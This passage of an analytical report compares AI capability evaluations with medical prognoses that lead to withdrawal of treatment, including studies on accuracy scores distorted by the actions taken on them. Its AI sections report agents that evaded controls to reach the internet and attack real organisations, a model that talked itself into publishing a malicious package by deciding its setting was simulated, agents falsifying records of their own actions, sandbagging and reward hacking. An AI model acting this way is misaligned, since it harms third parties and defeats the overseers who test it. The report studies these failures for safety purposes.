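|---|---|---|
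| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on matching scenarios and had no effect on held-out scenarios. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out fiction and news as well as research, so nobody can attribute the difference to evaluation reports. Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect. After post-training, the model that had seen the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. They also note that their models are far less capable than leading ones, that choosing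 between two written options is a simplistic test, and that they lacked the resources to repeat the training runs.

In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* One version of the model received 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another received the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third received neither. All three then went through training in reasoning, with no safety training. On the scenarios written by Tice and colleagues, the models still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic tests, where they held conversations or carried out tasks, the models showed no consistent difference. On one benchmark, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better.

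Training documents may change what a model says more easily than what it does. Models that learn to reward hack, which means earning a high score in training by cheating at the task, can start to misbehave more generally. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used artificial documents to teach a model that such cheating was compatible with being well aligned. The model kept expressing this belief even under hostile questioning, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Instructions during training that presented the cheating as acceptable largely prevented it.

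In their experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining alone. A 20,000-word evaluation report is perhaps 27,000 tokens, so it would take about 185,000 reports to match that. Each report also leads to news stories and online discussion, which multiply the amount of text, and text used late in training can have a larger effect. Even so, evaluation reports probably contribute little compared with fiction and commentary. The general effect is well supported in small models, but its importance for the most capable ones is doubtful.

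### Scores that understate capability

Poor elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have a reason to do this if it had learned to avoid retraining or restrictions and could tell that a high score would lead to them. To underperform only during tests, it would need evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested.

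*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence of evaluation awareness. The researchers wrote more than 1,000 scenarios to reveal deception, manipulation of tests and similar behaviour, and kept words such as "test" and "benchmark" out of the prompts. They assessed both the answers and the written reasoning of 11 models. The rate of risky behaviour ranged from 14.45% to 72.72%, and newer generations of models did much better than older ones. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them, but the newer models may also simply be better behaved. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare how the same model acts when it thinks it is being tested and when it does not. The study measured conduct, not capability, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model was hiding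 a dangerous skill.

The agents in the July incident were reasoning about their evaluation. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of those they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small. These agents wanted to pass, so their efforts would have made them look more capable than they were. A model that games a test may score too high or too low, depending on what it is trying to achieve.

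A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Early in its run, the Claude model that published the malicious package noted in its reasoning that doing so would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet connection was real. It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated and published the package. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If a model behaves dangerously because it thinks nothing is real, the result may overstate how willing it would be to do the same for a customer.

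Developers can honestly report a score that is too low. Further elicitation can only raise the estimate of a model's ability, so a developer whose model is just below a capability threshold never benefits, under its own rules, from another month of testing. It can stop and accurately report a result that underestimates the model. A developer can also get a lower score through its choice of how to score refusals, which decided whether GPT-Rosalind-6 reached OpenAI's threshold.

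Outsiders would find it hard to detect this bias, because a developer may report the tests it ran without mentioning the ones it decided against. Some incentives favor higher scores, since customers who defend computer networks want a model with strong cyber abilities. The risk of an understated score is probably greatest where a capability brings heavy obligations and few sales, as with biological weapons.

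### Whether to test or publish less

Tests can cause break-ins and reports can help attackers, but doing less of both would not change the model's abilities. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet in May, during training. Cancelling the July evaluation would have prevented the attack that month, but OpenAI would still have had a model that had learned to get around its controls.

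OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic to review its records and discover other breaches. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves. But the disclosure did not prevent the next incident. AISI's agents began targeting real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as later models improved.

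A better response is to contain the tests. AISI is building finer controls on network access, as well as monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It will also check that an agent can solve each task by the intended route, which would remove one of the main causes of the July incidents. Anthropic says it should have checked every path to the internet before starting. But an agent in a sealed environment can't do everything a real attacker could, so the result may understate the danger. The model may also be more likely to recognise that the setting is artificial. Evaluators can recover some realism by building convincing copies of websites and services inside the sealed environment, though this takes money and skill.

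The usual compromise on publication is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main findings and a few trusted people see the sensitive details. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations but planned to give METR all of them. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted transcripts and kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The public still has to trust the people with access. These investigators had only six days on site, but they took no payment from OpenAI, which makes their account easier to trust.

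Held-out tasks address the risk that developers will train towards a test. An evaluator can publish some sample questions, keep the rest secret and replace them from time to time. If a model does much better on the published questions than on equally difficult secret ones, it has probably learned the test. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good, so another evaluator should review them in private. Held-out tasks do not prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise that a question is a test without having seen it.

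## What medicine has learned from prognoses that lead to withdrawal of treatment

Intensive-care doctors, like AI evaluators, act on their predictions and then can't find out whether some of them were right. The best-studied example is coma after cardiac arrest. When the heart stops, the brain loses its oxygen supply, so the patient may stay unconscious even if doctors restart the heart. The doctors then have to predict whether the patient will recover.

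### How a death confirms a prognosis

European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest before making this prediction. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues note in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2026) that most patients who do well wake up within three or four days. Sedatives can also make brain damage look worse than it is.

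Doctors then combine several tests. They check whether the pupils react to light and whether the eyes blink when touched. They record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). They also stimulate a nerve in the arm and look for a response in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They may also scan the brain and measure neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a substance that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. Each bad result is an unfavourable marker, and the guidelines recommend at least two before doctors conclude that a poor outcome is likely.

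If the prognosis is poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, for instance by switching off the ventilator. The patient then almost always dies. In a 2026 hospital audit, *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, 68 of 69 such patients died in hospital, and the other was transferred. Anyone who checks the records later sees a poor prognosis followed by a death and counts the prognosis as correct, even if the patient would have woken up a week later with continued treatment.

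According to *Burying our mistakes* (2020), as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. Patients whom doctors expect to do badly may also miss out on brain surgery or close monitoring, so a pessimistic prediction can contribute to a death even if nobody withdraws life support.

### Mistakes that nobody can discover

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how withdrawing treatment because of a prognosis affects medical knowledge. It describes a hypothetical 62-year-old man, Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to stop treatment, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will learn from the mistake.

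Mertens and colleagues call the prognosis a transformative self-fulfilling prophecy if Hans would have recovered with continued treatment, because it changed his outcome. If he would have done badly anyway, they call it operative, because it determined how the poor outcome came about but not whether it did. Doctors mostly worry about transformative cases, since those patients die unnecessarily. Operative cases are also a problem for research, because nobody can tell the two kinds apart afterwards. Even a correct prognosis therefore provides no evidence that the test behind it works.

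After an optimistic prognosis, by contrast, doctors continue treatment, and if the patient never regains consciousness, they can see that they were wrong. These cases are distressing for everyone involved, and doctors remember them. Mertens and colleagues suggest that this may make doctors more pessimistic over time, because they regularly see optimistic prognoses turn out wrong but never find out which pessimistic ones were wrong.

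Doctors can check a pessimistic prognosis by continuing treatment and waiting, but if the prognosis is right, the patient may survive in a condition that he or she would never have accepted. Mertens and colleagues therefore think that ethical care often requires withdrawing treatment. But they object when doctors fail to acknowledge that the decision to withdraw it settled an outcome that had been uncertain.

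Hidden mistakes in an old test can also make a new test look less accurate than it is. Suppose researchers are evaluating a new test while doctors still rely on an old one. The old test wrongly indicates that a patient cannot recover, and the new test correctly indicates that she can. The doctors follow the old test and withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the researchers record the new test as wrong. The risk is real, since one estimate that Mertens and colleagues cite puts the false-positive rate of the nerve-stimulation test at 7.7%, where a false positive is an unfavourable result in a patient who could have recovered.

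Doctors may also see the results of the new test and withdraw treatment because of them, and the deaths that follow then appear to confirm the test. In a review of 73 studies, only nine reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. Once hospitals adopt a test, its results and the patients' deaths become training data for prediction software. The software then learns the doctors' past judgements, including their mistakes, and can look accurate while harming patients.

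Mertens and colleagues recommend adjusting for the known error rates of older tests and, where patient care allows, withholding research results from the doctors treating the patients. If a doctor asks to see a patient's results, researchers should remove that patient from the data. They also suggest working with countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment.

### What experts think the patients could have done

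In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered, using the records of 2,391 people who arrived comatose at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had an observed poor outcome, meaning they either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive.

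The remaining 1,431 patients had uncertain outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them in this group because doctors might have treated them less aggressively, for example by not offering dialysis.

The researchers recruited 38 international experts, who reviewed every uncertain case in groups of three or four. The experts saw the original brain scans and EEGs and could ask for more information from the medical record. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took the experts a total of 1,032 hours.

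| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 cases (63.8%) | 227 cases (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 cases (31.0%) | 70 cases (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 cases (14.2%) | 18 cases (1.3%) |

In the reviews, experts disagreed about whether the patient had any realistic chance of recovery in 686 cases, or nearly half. The 64% in the first row is not the share of patients who would have recovered. One relatively hopeful expert was enough to count a case toward that figure, and a 1% chance of recovery still means a 99% chance of a poor outcome. The median estimate was below 1%.

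Elmer and colleagues also calculated how much the uncertain cases could change the share of good outcomes. If none of the 1,431 patients would have recovered, the share is 620 out of 2,391, or 26%. If all of them would have, it is 2,051 out of 2,391, or 86%. A doctor can't use a range that wide to judge whether a test is reliable. The upper limit falls to 62% if only the deaths of the 867 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew on neurological grounds count as uncertain.

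Researchers can't solve the problem by excluding patients who died after treatment was withdrawn. Doctors decide whose treatment to withdraw partly from test results, so the remaining patients differ from those excluded. Doctors also don't know in advance which group a new patient will belong to.

The experts did well on the only check the researchers could make. Elmer and colleagues included 30 cases of patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and even the most pessimistic estimate of these patients' chance of recovery was above 25%. The researchers could not check the estimates for patients who had died, because nobody knows what would have happened if their treatment had continued.

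The experts knew that the patients in the uncertain cases had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely. They had also trained in hospitals where a pessimistic prognosis usually led to death, so they had never received proper feedback on their pessimism. Both would tend to make their estimates too low, though nobody can measure by how much. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders. All the patients came from one centre, although its withdrawal rate was similar to that in larger studies.

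A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up, yet half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours. Some of the patients who woke late could therefore have died if their doctors had withdrawn treatment that early.

### Patients who stayed on life support

Researchers can study patients whose treatment continued, rather than asking experts. Goetze and colleagues followed people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. They excluded patients whose doctors withdrew treatment in the first four weeks, which left 101 with a known outcome at 12 months. Of these, 33 had a good outcome (at most moderate disability) and 68 had a poor one, including 43 who died.

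The table shows how many of the patients with a good outcome had each unfavourable marker. The totals differ because not every patient had every test.

| Unfavourable marker | Latest result in first 7 days | Latest result in first 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil and corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17.2%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) |
| Highly abnormal EEG | 2 of 19 (10.5%) | 0 of 20 |
| No cortical response to nerve stimulation | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
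| High NSE | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

In the first week, 24 patients lacked these reflexes, and five of them later recovered well. A doctor who predicted a poor outcome from that sign alone would have been wrong for roughly one in five of these patients.

Combining markers and waiting longer both reduced the errors. When markers were assessed within seven days, 15 patients had two or more unfavourable ones. One of them went on to have a good outcome, and that patient had no unfavourable markers left by the second week. When markers were assessed within 14 days, 16 patients had two or more, and none had a good outcome. This is reassuring, but the group was small. Even if 17% of such patients had good outcomes, a sample of 16 would include none about one time in twenty. The two-marker rule also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, so most families would still have faced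 an uncertain prognosis.

A more serious problem is that Goetze and colleagues had to exclude 39 patients because doctors had withdrawn their treatment early. If two of those patients had two unfavourable markers but would have recovered if treatment had continued, the rule's false-positive rate would be about 6% instead of zero.

Goetze and colleagues argue that a self-fulfilling effect is unlikely, because the excluded patients had worse test results than even the patients who did badly with continued treatment. For example, 48% of the excluded patients had no cortical response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients with poor outcomes. A statistical model based on the 101 patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. But the doctors had seen the test results when they decided whether to withdraw treatment, so most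 of the excluded patients would have had bad results whether or not the tests were accurate. Goetze and colleagues accept that they cannot check the model against the excluded patients and cannot rule out a self-fulfilling effect.

Studies from places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment avoid much of this selection. South Korea has tightly restricted withdrawal since 2018. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers 130 patients at a Korean hospital where doctors normally consider withdrawal only after brain death. Six of the 62 patients with good outcomes had lacked pupil and corneal reflexes, but no combination of two or more markers wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues report the same result for pairs of recommended markers in a larger Korean registry and in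 an Italian study where doctors did not withdraw treatment.

*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries among Berlin patients who remained on life support despite poor test results. Single tests were sometimes wrong, however. A 67-year-old woman had a favourable outcome although her EEG showed almost no activity more than four days after her doctors had stopped continuous sedation. One patient also recovered well despite an NSE level above the threshold that produced no errors in the German study.

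These studies don't completely remove the effect of a prognosis, because a doctor who expects a patient to die may keep the ventilator running but try less hard to treat an infection. Continuing treatment also means that more patients survive with a poor outcome. In a 2025 comparison, 12% of the Korean and Italian patients did, compared with 4% of patients in trials that allowed withdrawal.

### Comparing similar patients

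Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment on neurological grounds more than 72 hours after the arrest. For each, they looked for a similar patient in the Korean registry or the Italian study who had stayed on life support.

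To find matches, the researchers calculated a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics would have treatment withdrawn. The score took account of age, the cause of the arrest, how long it took to restart the heart and other factors. Matched patients also had to have the same number of unfavourable markers.

No patient with at least two unfavourable markers had a good outcome after six months, whether or not treatment was withdrawn. In this group, 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the matched Italian patients were alive, all with severe disability. Lagebrant and colleagues judged the risk of a self-fulfilling prognosis negligible for these patients.

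The results were very different across all the matched patients, including those with one unfavourable marker or none. At most one patient (0.3%) whose doctors withdrew treatment had a good outcome, compared with 18% of the matched Korean patients and 26% of the Italians. Because nobody with two or more unfavourable markers recovered, the difference came from patients whose prognosis was still uncertain under the guidelines. Yet 39% of the 497 withdrawals involved patients without two recorded unfavourable markers.

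Matching can only account for what researchers have recorded. A doctor may have noticed something that was never recorded, or known that a patient did not want to live with a disability. The groups also came from different health systems. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that up to 18% of patients with an uncertain prognosis might have recovered well, and describe this estimate as exploratory. But a hidden difference between the groups would have to be very large to explain the gap between 0.3% and 18%.

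These results help explain the disagreements among Elmer's experts. Doctors can reliably recognise some hopeless cases if they wait and combine tests. The hidden mistakes are probably concentrated among the other patients and those whose doctors decide too early.

Researchers have applied the same method to traumatic brain injury, where recovery can take longer. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) used data from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of such injuries. The data covered 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 trauma centres over seven and a half years, according to *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The investigators paired patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment with patients who had a similar estimated probability of withdrawal but stayed on life support.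 The matched patients' outcomes suggest that a substantial proportion of those who died after withdrawal would either have died anyway or have regained at least some independence within six months.

A later study followed Pittsburgh patients from TRACK-TBI for two years. According to UPMC (2026), the medical centre that treated them, the study suggests that more than one in three of the patients who died after treatment was withdrawn could have achieved partial independence. The same warning about unrecorded differences applies, perhaps more strongly, because a family's decision may reflect things about the patient that no trauma database contains.

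### Safeguards in clinical trials

Self-fulfilling prognoses can also bias trials of new treatments. If doctors expect one group of patients to do worse, they may withdraw treatment from that group sooner, and the new treatment will look harmful.

STEPCARE, an international trial that plans to enrol 3,500 patients, has several rules to prevent this, described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025). Doctors may not withdraw treatment for a presumed poor neurological outcome until a formal assessment at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. A doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received then makes the prognosis, following guidelines that call for several kinds of test. This doctor gives no advice about withdrawal, which the treating team and the family decide. Other assessors, who also don't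 know the treatment, record how the patient is doing after 30 days and six months.

The trial allows doctors to withdraw treatment earlier in some cases, such as when a patient has irreversible failure of several organs or has left instructions refusing it. The researchers will write two versions of the summary, one for each possible assignment of the groups, and agree on their conclusions before they learn which group was which.

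These rules protect the comparison between treatments from bias better than they protect the prognosis. The assessor doesn't know the patient's treatment group, but the treating doctors learn the prognosis and can act on it. If the tests predict poor outcomes too often, they will do so in both groups, and patients in both will die after treatment is withdrawn because of a mistaken prognosis. Testing the prognosis itself would require hiding it from the people who decide about withdrawal, which is often unethical.

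Delay also depends on doctors following the protocol. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* examined an earlier trial with similar rules. Treatment was withdrawn a median of 141 hours after the arrest in patients who had the formal assessment, and 53 hours after it in those who did not. The groups aren't directly comparable, since withdrawals without the assessment were less often for neurological reasons, but the figures show that treatment can be withdrawn before a careful assessment takes place.

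### A worked example with 100 patients

Suppose doctors at a hospital tell the families of 100 comatose patients that there is no hope of recovery. Ninety families agree to withdraw treatment, and the patients die. The other ten families refuse. Eight of their relatives die or never regain consciousness, and two recover.

The hospital's records show a poor outcome in 98 of the 100 cases, but the prognosis was tested only in the ten patients who stayed on life support. It was wrong for two of them. Nobody knows how many of the other 90 could have recovered. The doctors were wrong about two patients if none of the 90 could have, and about 92 if all of them could have. The data alone are therefore compatible with an error rate anywhere between 2% and 92%, so they don't show that the doctors were right 98% of the time.

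The 20% error rate among the ten may not hold for the other patients. Applying it to everyone gives 20 wrong prognoses and 18 avoidable deaths. That is a fair estimate if the ten families refused for reasons unrelated to the patients' condition, such as religious belief. But if they refused because they had seen a hand move, the ten were healthier than the rest and 20% is too high. It could also be too low, for instance if the patients whose families refused were mostly younger and more severely injured.

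Outside evidence can narrow the range. Suppose that 60 of the 90 patients had two or more unfavourable markers after two weeks, and that studies from countries where doctors do not withdraw treatment show that such patients almost never recover. Then only the other 30 are in doubt, and the error rate lies between 2% and 32%. This range is still wide, and it holds only if the foreign patients were similar enough, but it is much more informative than the hospital's records alone.

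### How far the comparison with AI holds

In both medicine and AI, acting on an alarming prediction hides the error if it was a false alarm, but errors from excessive optimism stay visible. Researchers in either field cannot ethically withhold the response just to see what happens.

Withdrawing treatment makes a mistaken prognosis look right, so doctors may become too confident in their pessimism. AI safeguards usually make a correct warning look wrong by preventing the harm it predicted, and directors of an AI company may then stop believing their evaluators.

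AI evaluators have some advantages over doctors in checking their predictions. Withdrawing treatment almost always ends in death, which leaves little evidence of whether the patient would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues do mention attempts to check a prognosis by studying the brain after death. Evaluators can learn something from failed safeguards and blocked attempts, and they can also retest an old model.

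In most other respects medicine is much better off. Lagebrant and colleagues started with more than 4,000 eligible patients, who had all suffered the same kind of emergency and whose outcomes were known within six months. AI developers have made few comparable decisions, each about a different model. The harms they fear most are also rare. If the chance of a serious incident with a protected model is 1% a year, it would take about 1,000 years of use, added up across models, to observe ten incidents.

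One patient's recovery also seldom depends on whether doctors withdraw treatment from another. But an attacker who can't use one AI model can try another, so a rival's unprotected model is an imperfect guide to what would have happened if the evaluated model had lacked safeguards. AI evaluators can adopt expert review and blinding from medicine, but they lack its supply of similar cases.

The error rate would be even harder to estimate for AI models than in the 100-patient example. In that example, the rate was known to be at least 2% only because ten families refused to withdraw treatment and two of those patients recovered. If developers add effective safeguards to every model that evaluators call dangerous, there are no such exceptions, and a record without incidents is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

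## Judging past predictions after people have acted on them

Statisticians have shown that when hospitals act on their predictions, the usual accuracy measures can improve because patients died who could have lived, or get worse because a treatment worked. Hospitals at least have many predictions to check. AI developers usually have a single warning about a single model, followed by a period in which nothing happened, which makes their predictions harder to judge.

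### Accuracy scores after doctors follow a model

Many hospitals use outcome prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as surviving six months or having a heart attack. Researchers judge these models partly by discrimination, meaning how well they rank patients. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gave a higher estimate to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Researchers also check calibration, meaning that if a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of a heart attack, about 40 of them should have one.

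Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine what happens to both measures once doctors use a model to decide whom to treat. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the earlier policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors adopt it. A model can be both. This technical use of "self-fulfilling" concerns the model's score across all patients, not whether a prediction made any one patient's outcome more likely.

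Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to give it only to the patients it expects to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who don't.

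The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in an earlier version of the paper. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors whom the model put in the group with better prospects, and specificity is the share of those who died whom it put in the other group. Under the old policy, both are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, sensitivity is 60 out of 80 (75%) and specificity is 80 out of 120 (67%), so the AUC rises to 0.71 and the model looks better, even though 20 more patients have died.

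Suppose another hospital uses a model to prevent heart attacks. Before it had the model, it gave nobody preventive drugs, and 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients had a heart attack. Sensitivity was 40 out of 50 and specificity was 90 out of 150, so the AUC was 0.70. Doctors then give the drugs to the high-risk patients, and only 20 of them have a heart attack. Sensitivity falls to 20 out of 30 and specificity to 90 out of 170, which gives an AUC of 0.60. The AUC fell because the model helped prevent 20 heart attacks, but a regulator who went by AUC alone would keep the cancer model and withdraw this one.

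The AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move further apart and falls when they move closer together. The groups can move apart because the patients with poor prospects do even worse or because the patients with good prospects do even better. To tell which has happened, one has to know whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities:

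| Earlier policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients likely to do well | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients likely to do well | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

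The cancer example belongs in the top row and the heart example in the bottom row. Adding safeguards only to AI models that evaluators flag as dangerous also resembles that row. If there were hundreds of such models, effective safeguards would make the evaluators look worse at telling dangerous models from harmless ones.

A model that is highly accurate before doctors adopt it can still harm patients, because the result depends on how treatment changes and whom it helps. Even in simulations limited to treatments that help patients on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after adoption.

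### What calibration reveals

In both examples, checking the models' calibration would have shown that something had changed. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. The heart model predicted that 40% of high-risk patients would have heart attacks, but only 20% did.

Suppose a model is well calibrated on historical data, and doctors then use it to decide which patients to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the model will still be well calibrated afterwards only if using it did not affect outcomes in any group, either because treatment did not change or because the change made no difference.

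The reason is simple arithmetic. If the model fitted the old data perfectly, then for each group

observed rate − predicted rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment,

where the change is +1 if doctors start treating the group, −1 if they stop and 0 if they do neither. Radiotherapy raised survival among patients with fast-growing tumours by 20 percentage points, and doctors stopped giving it, so survival came out 20 points below the prediction. The heart drugs lowered the rate of heart attacks by 20 points, and doctors started giving them, so that rate also came out 20 points below the prediction. What looks like the model's error is the effect of the doctors' decision.

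A hospital could use the gap between predicted and actual outcomes to measure the effect of its new policy if nothing else changed at the same time. But in practice, a better drug may arrive, or another hospital may start sending sicker patients. Poor calibration can also mean that the model was bad, which is how people usually interpret it.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple case in which the model sorts patients by one feature with two values, such as fast or slow tumour growth. They also assume that doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model arrived, and that the mix of patients stays the same afterwards. Comatose patients don't fit these assumptions, because doctors were already withdrawing treatment from some of them based on test results, so the table can't show whether a prognosis after cardiac arrest is sound. But one realistic counterexample is enough to show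 that a rising AUC doesn't prove a model is safe to use, and more complicated cases are unlikely to make AUC a better guide.

### Retraining on the results

Retraining a model on recent data, the obvious response when its accuracy drops, can make things worse. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that users' responses to a model can change the data about the outcomes it predicts. The better the model and the treatment work, the sooner the model seems to deteriorate, so they caution that retraining may not always be the best response.

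*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses influenza vaccination as an example. A risk assessment shows that influenza is dangerous, so most people get vaccinated and few fall ill. A later assessment based on the new figures finds little risk, which makes vaccination look unnecessary. The new figures are accurate, but they describe the risk to a vaccinated population. A developer makes the same mistake if it drops a safeguard because no incident occurred while the safeguard was in place.

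The error is harder to notice inside a complicated model. Suppose a model gives patients on a certain drug high risk scores because such patients are often admitted to hospital as emergencies. Doctors see the scores and take these patients off the drug, so fewer of them need emergency care. If analysts then retrain the model using the original prescriptions and the later admissions, it will underestimate how dangerous the drug is. Its new estimates describe patients whose doctors can see the old score, so they no longer apply once the new score replaces it.

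Repeated retraining can make predictions swing back and forth. In the heart example, suppose doctors give drugs to any group whose predicted risk is above 30%. The original model predicts a 40% risk for the high-risk group, so doctors treat those patients and 20% of them have heart attacks. The retrained model predicts 20%, so doctors stop treatment and the rate returns to 40%. The next model predicts 40%, and the cycle repeats. Patients go without an effective treatment half the time, even though each model accurately describes the previous period.

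Liley and colleagues prove that such swings can continue indefinitely if people respond strongly to the score. If people respond more gently, the predictions can settle at a value that already accounts for the response, though this value will not generally be the one that prevents the most harm. The analysis assumes that each new model ignores data from earlier periods. An analyst who kept the old data might notice the swings, but would still have to determine whether the old model failed because the world had changed or because doctors had acted on its predictions.

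Self-fulfilling predictions are a different problem because retraining can make them permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital does not offer ECMO and the patient dies. When analysts retrain the model after several years of such decisions, it predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital will not find out because it never offers it to them. With the heart model, mistakenly stopping treatment at least leads to heart attacks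 that analysts can count.

These examples are hypothetical, but simulations using real records suggest that the effect could be large. Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data on 130,000 critical-care admissions to simulate several ways of updating models. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023), one model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, and no updating method worked in every situation.

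One possible remedy is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests this for software that judges whether treatment is futile. The method requires enough patients whose treatment did not depend on a prediction. Hospitals may have such patients, but a developer that adds safeguards to every model its evaluators flag would have no data on the harm those models would cause without safeguards.

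### What a quiet year shows about a single warning

No one can calculate AUC or calibration from a single warning. At most, they can assess how strongly the outcome supports one explanation over another.

A useful first check is whether the warning could have affected the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) lists the conditions a prediction must meet to fulfil itself. People must find it credible and act on it, and the outcome must be sensitive to what they do. The same conditions apply to a prediction that defeats itself. If a company ignores its evaluators and releases a model without safeguards, anyone can compare the warning directly with what happens next.

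In the running example, the evaluators estimated a 10% risk without safeguards and a 1% risk with them, and the company added the safeguards. After a year without incident, a director called the 10% figure alarmist. Suppose the director thinks both risks were a hundred times lower, at 0.1% and 0.01%. An outsider who doesn't know whom to believe starts by giving each side a 50% chance of being right.

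Bayes' rule tells the outsider how to update. The odds in favour of the evaluators change in proportion to how probable each side's figures made the outcome. With safeguards, a quiet year was 99% likely if the evaluators were right and 99.99% likely if the director was. The chance that the evaluators were right becomes

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.9999) = 49.8%.

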